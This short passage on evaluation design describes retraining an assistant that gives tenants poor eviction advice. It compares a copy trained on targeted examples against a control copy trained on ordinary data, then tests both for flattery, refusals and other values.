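Suppose testers find that an assistant gives tenants bad advice about illegal evictions. The developer could write a few hundred varied examples, each with a sound answer and a plausible bad one, and train one copy of the model to give the sound answers. A second copy would be trained on the same number of ordinary examples for comparison. The testers would then ask both copies new questions about evictions and test them for flattery, refusals and a wide range of other values. Training twice is expensive, and Rosser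 and Lee found that retraining was already the largest cost in their experiments. But without the second copy, the developer could credit the new examples with an improvement that any additional training would have produced.
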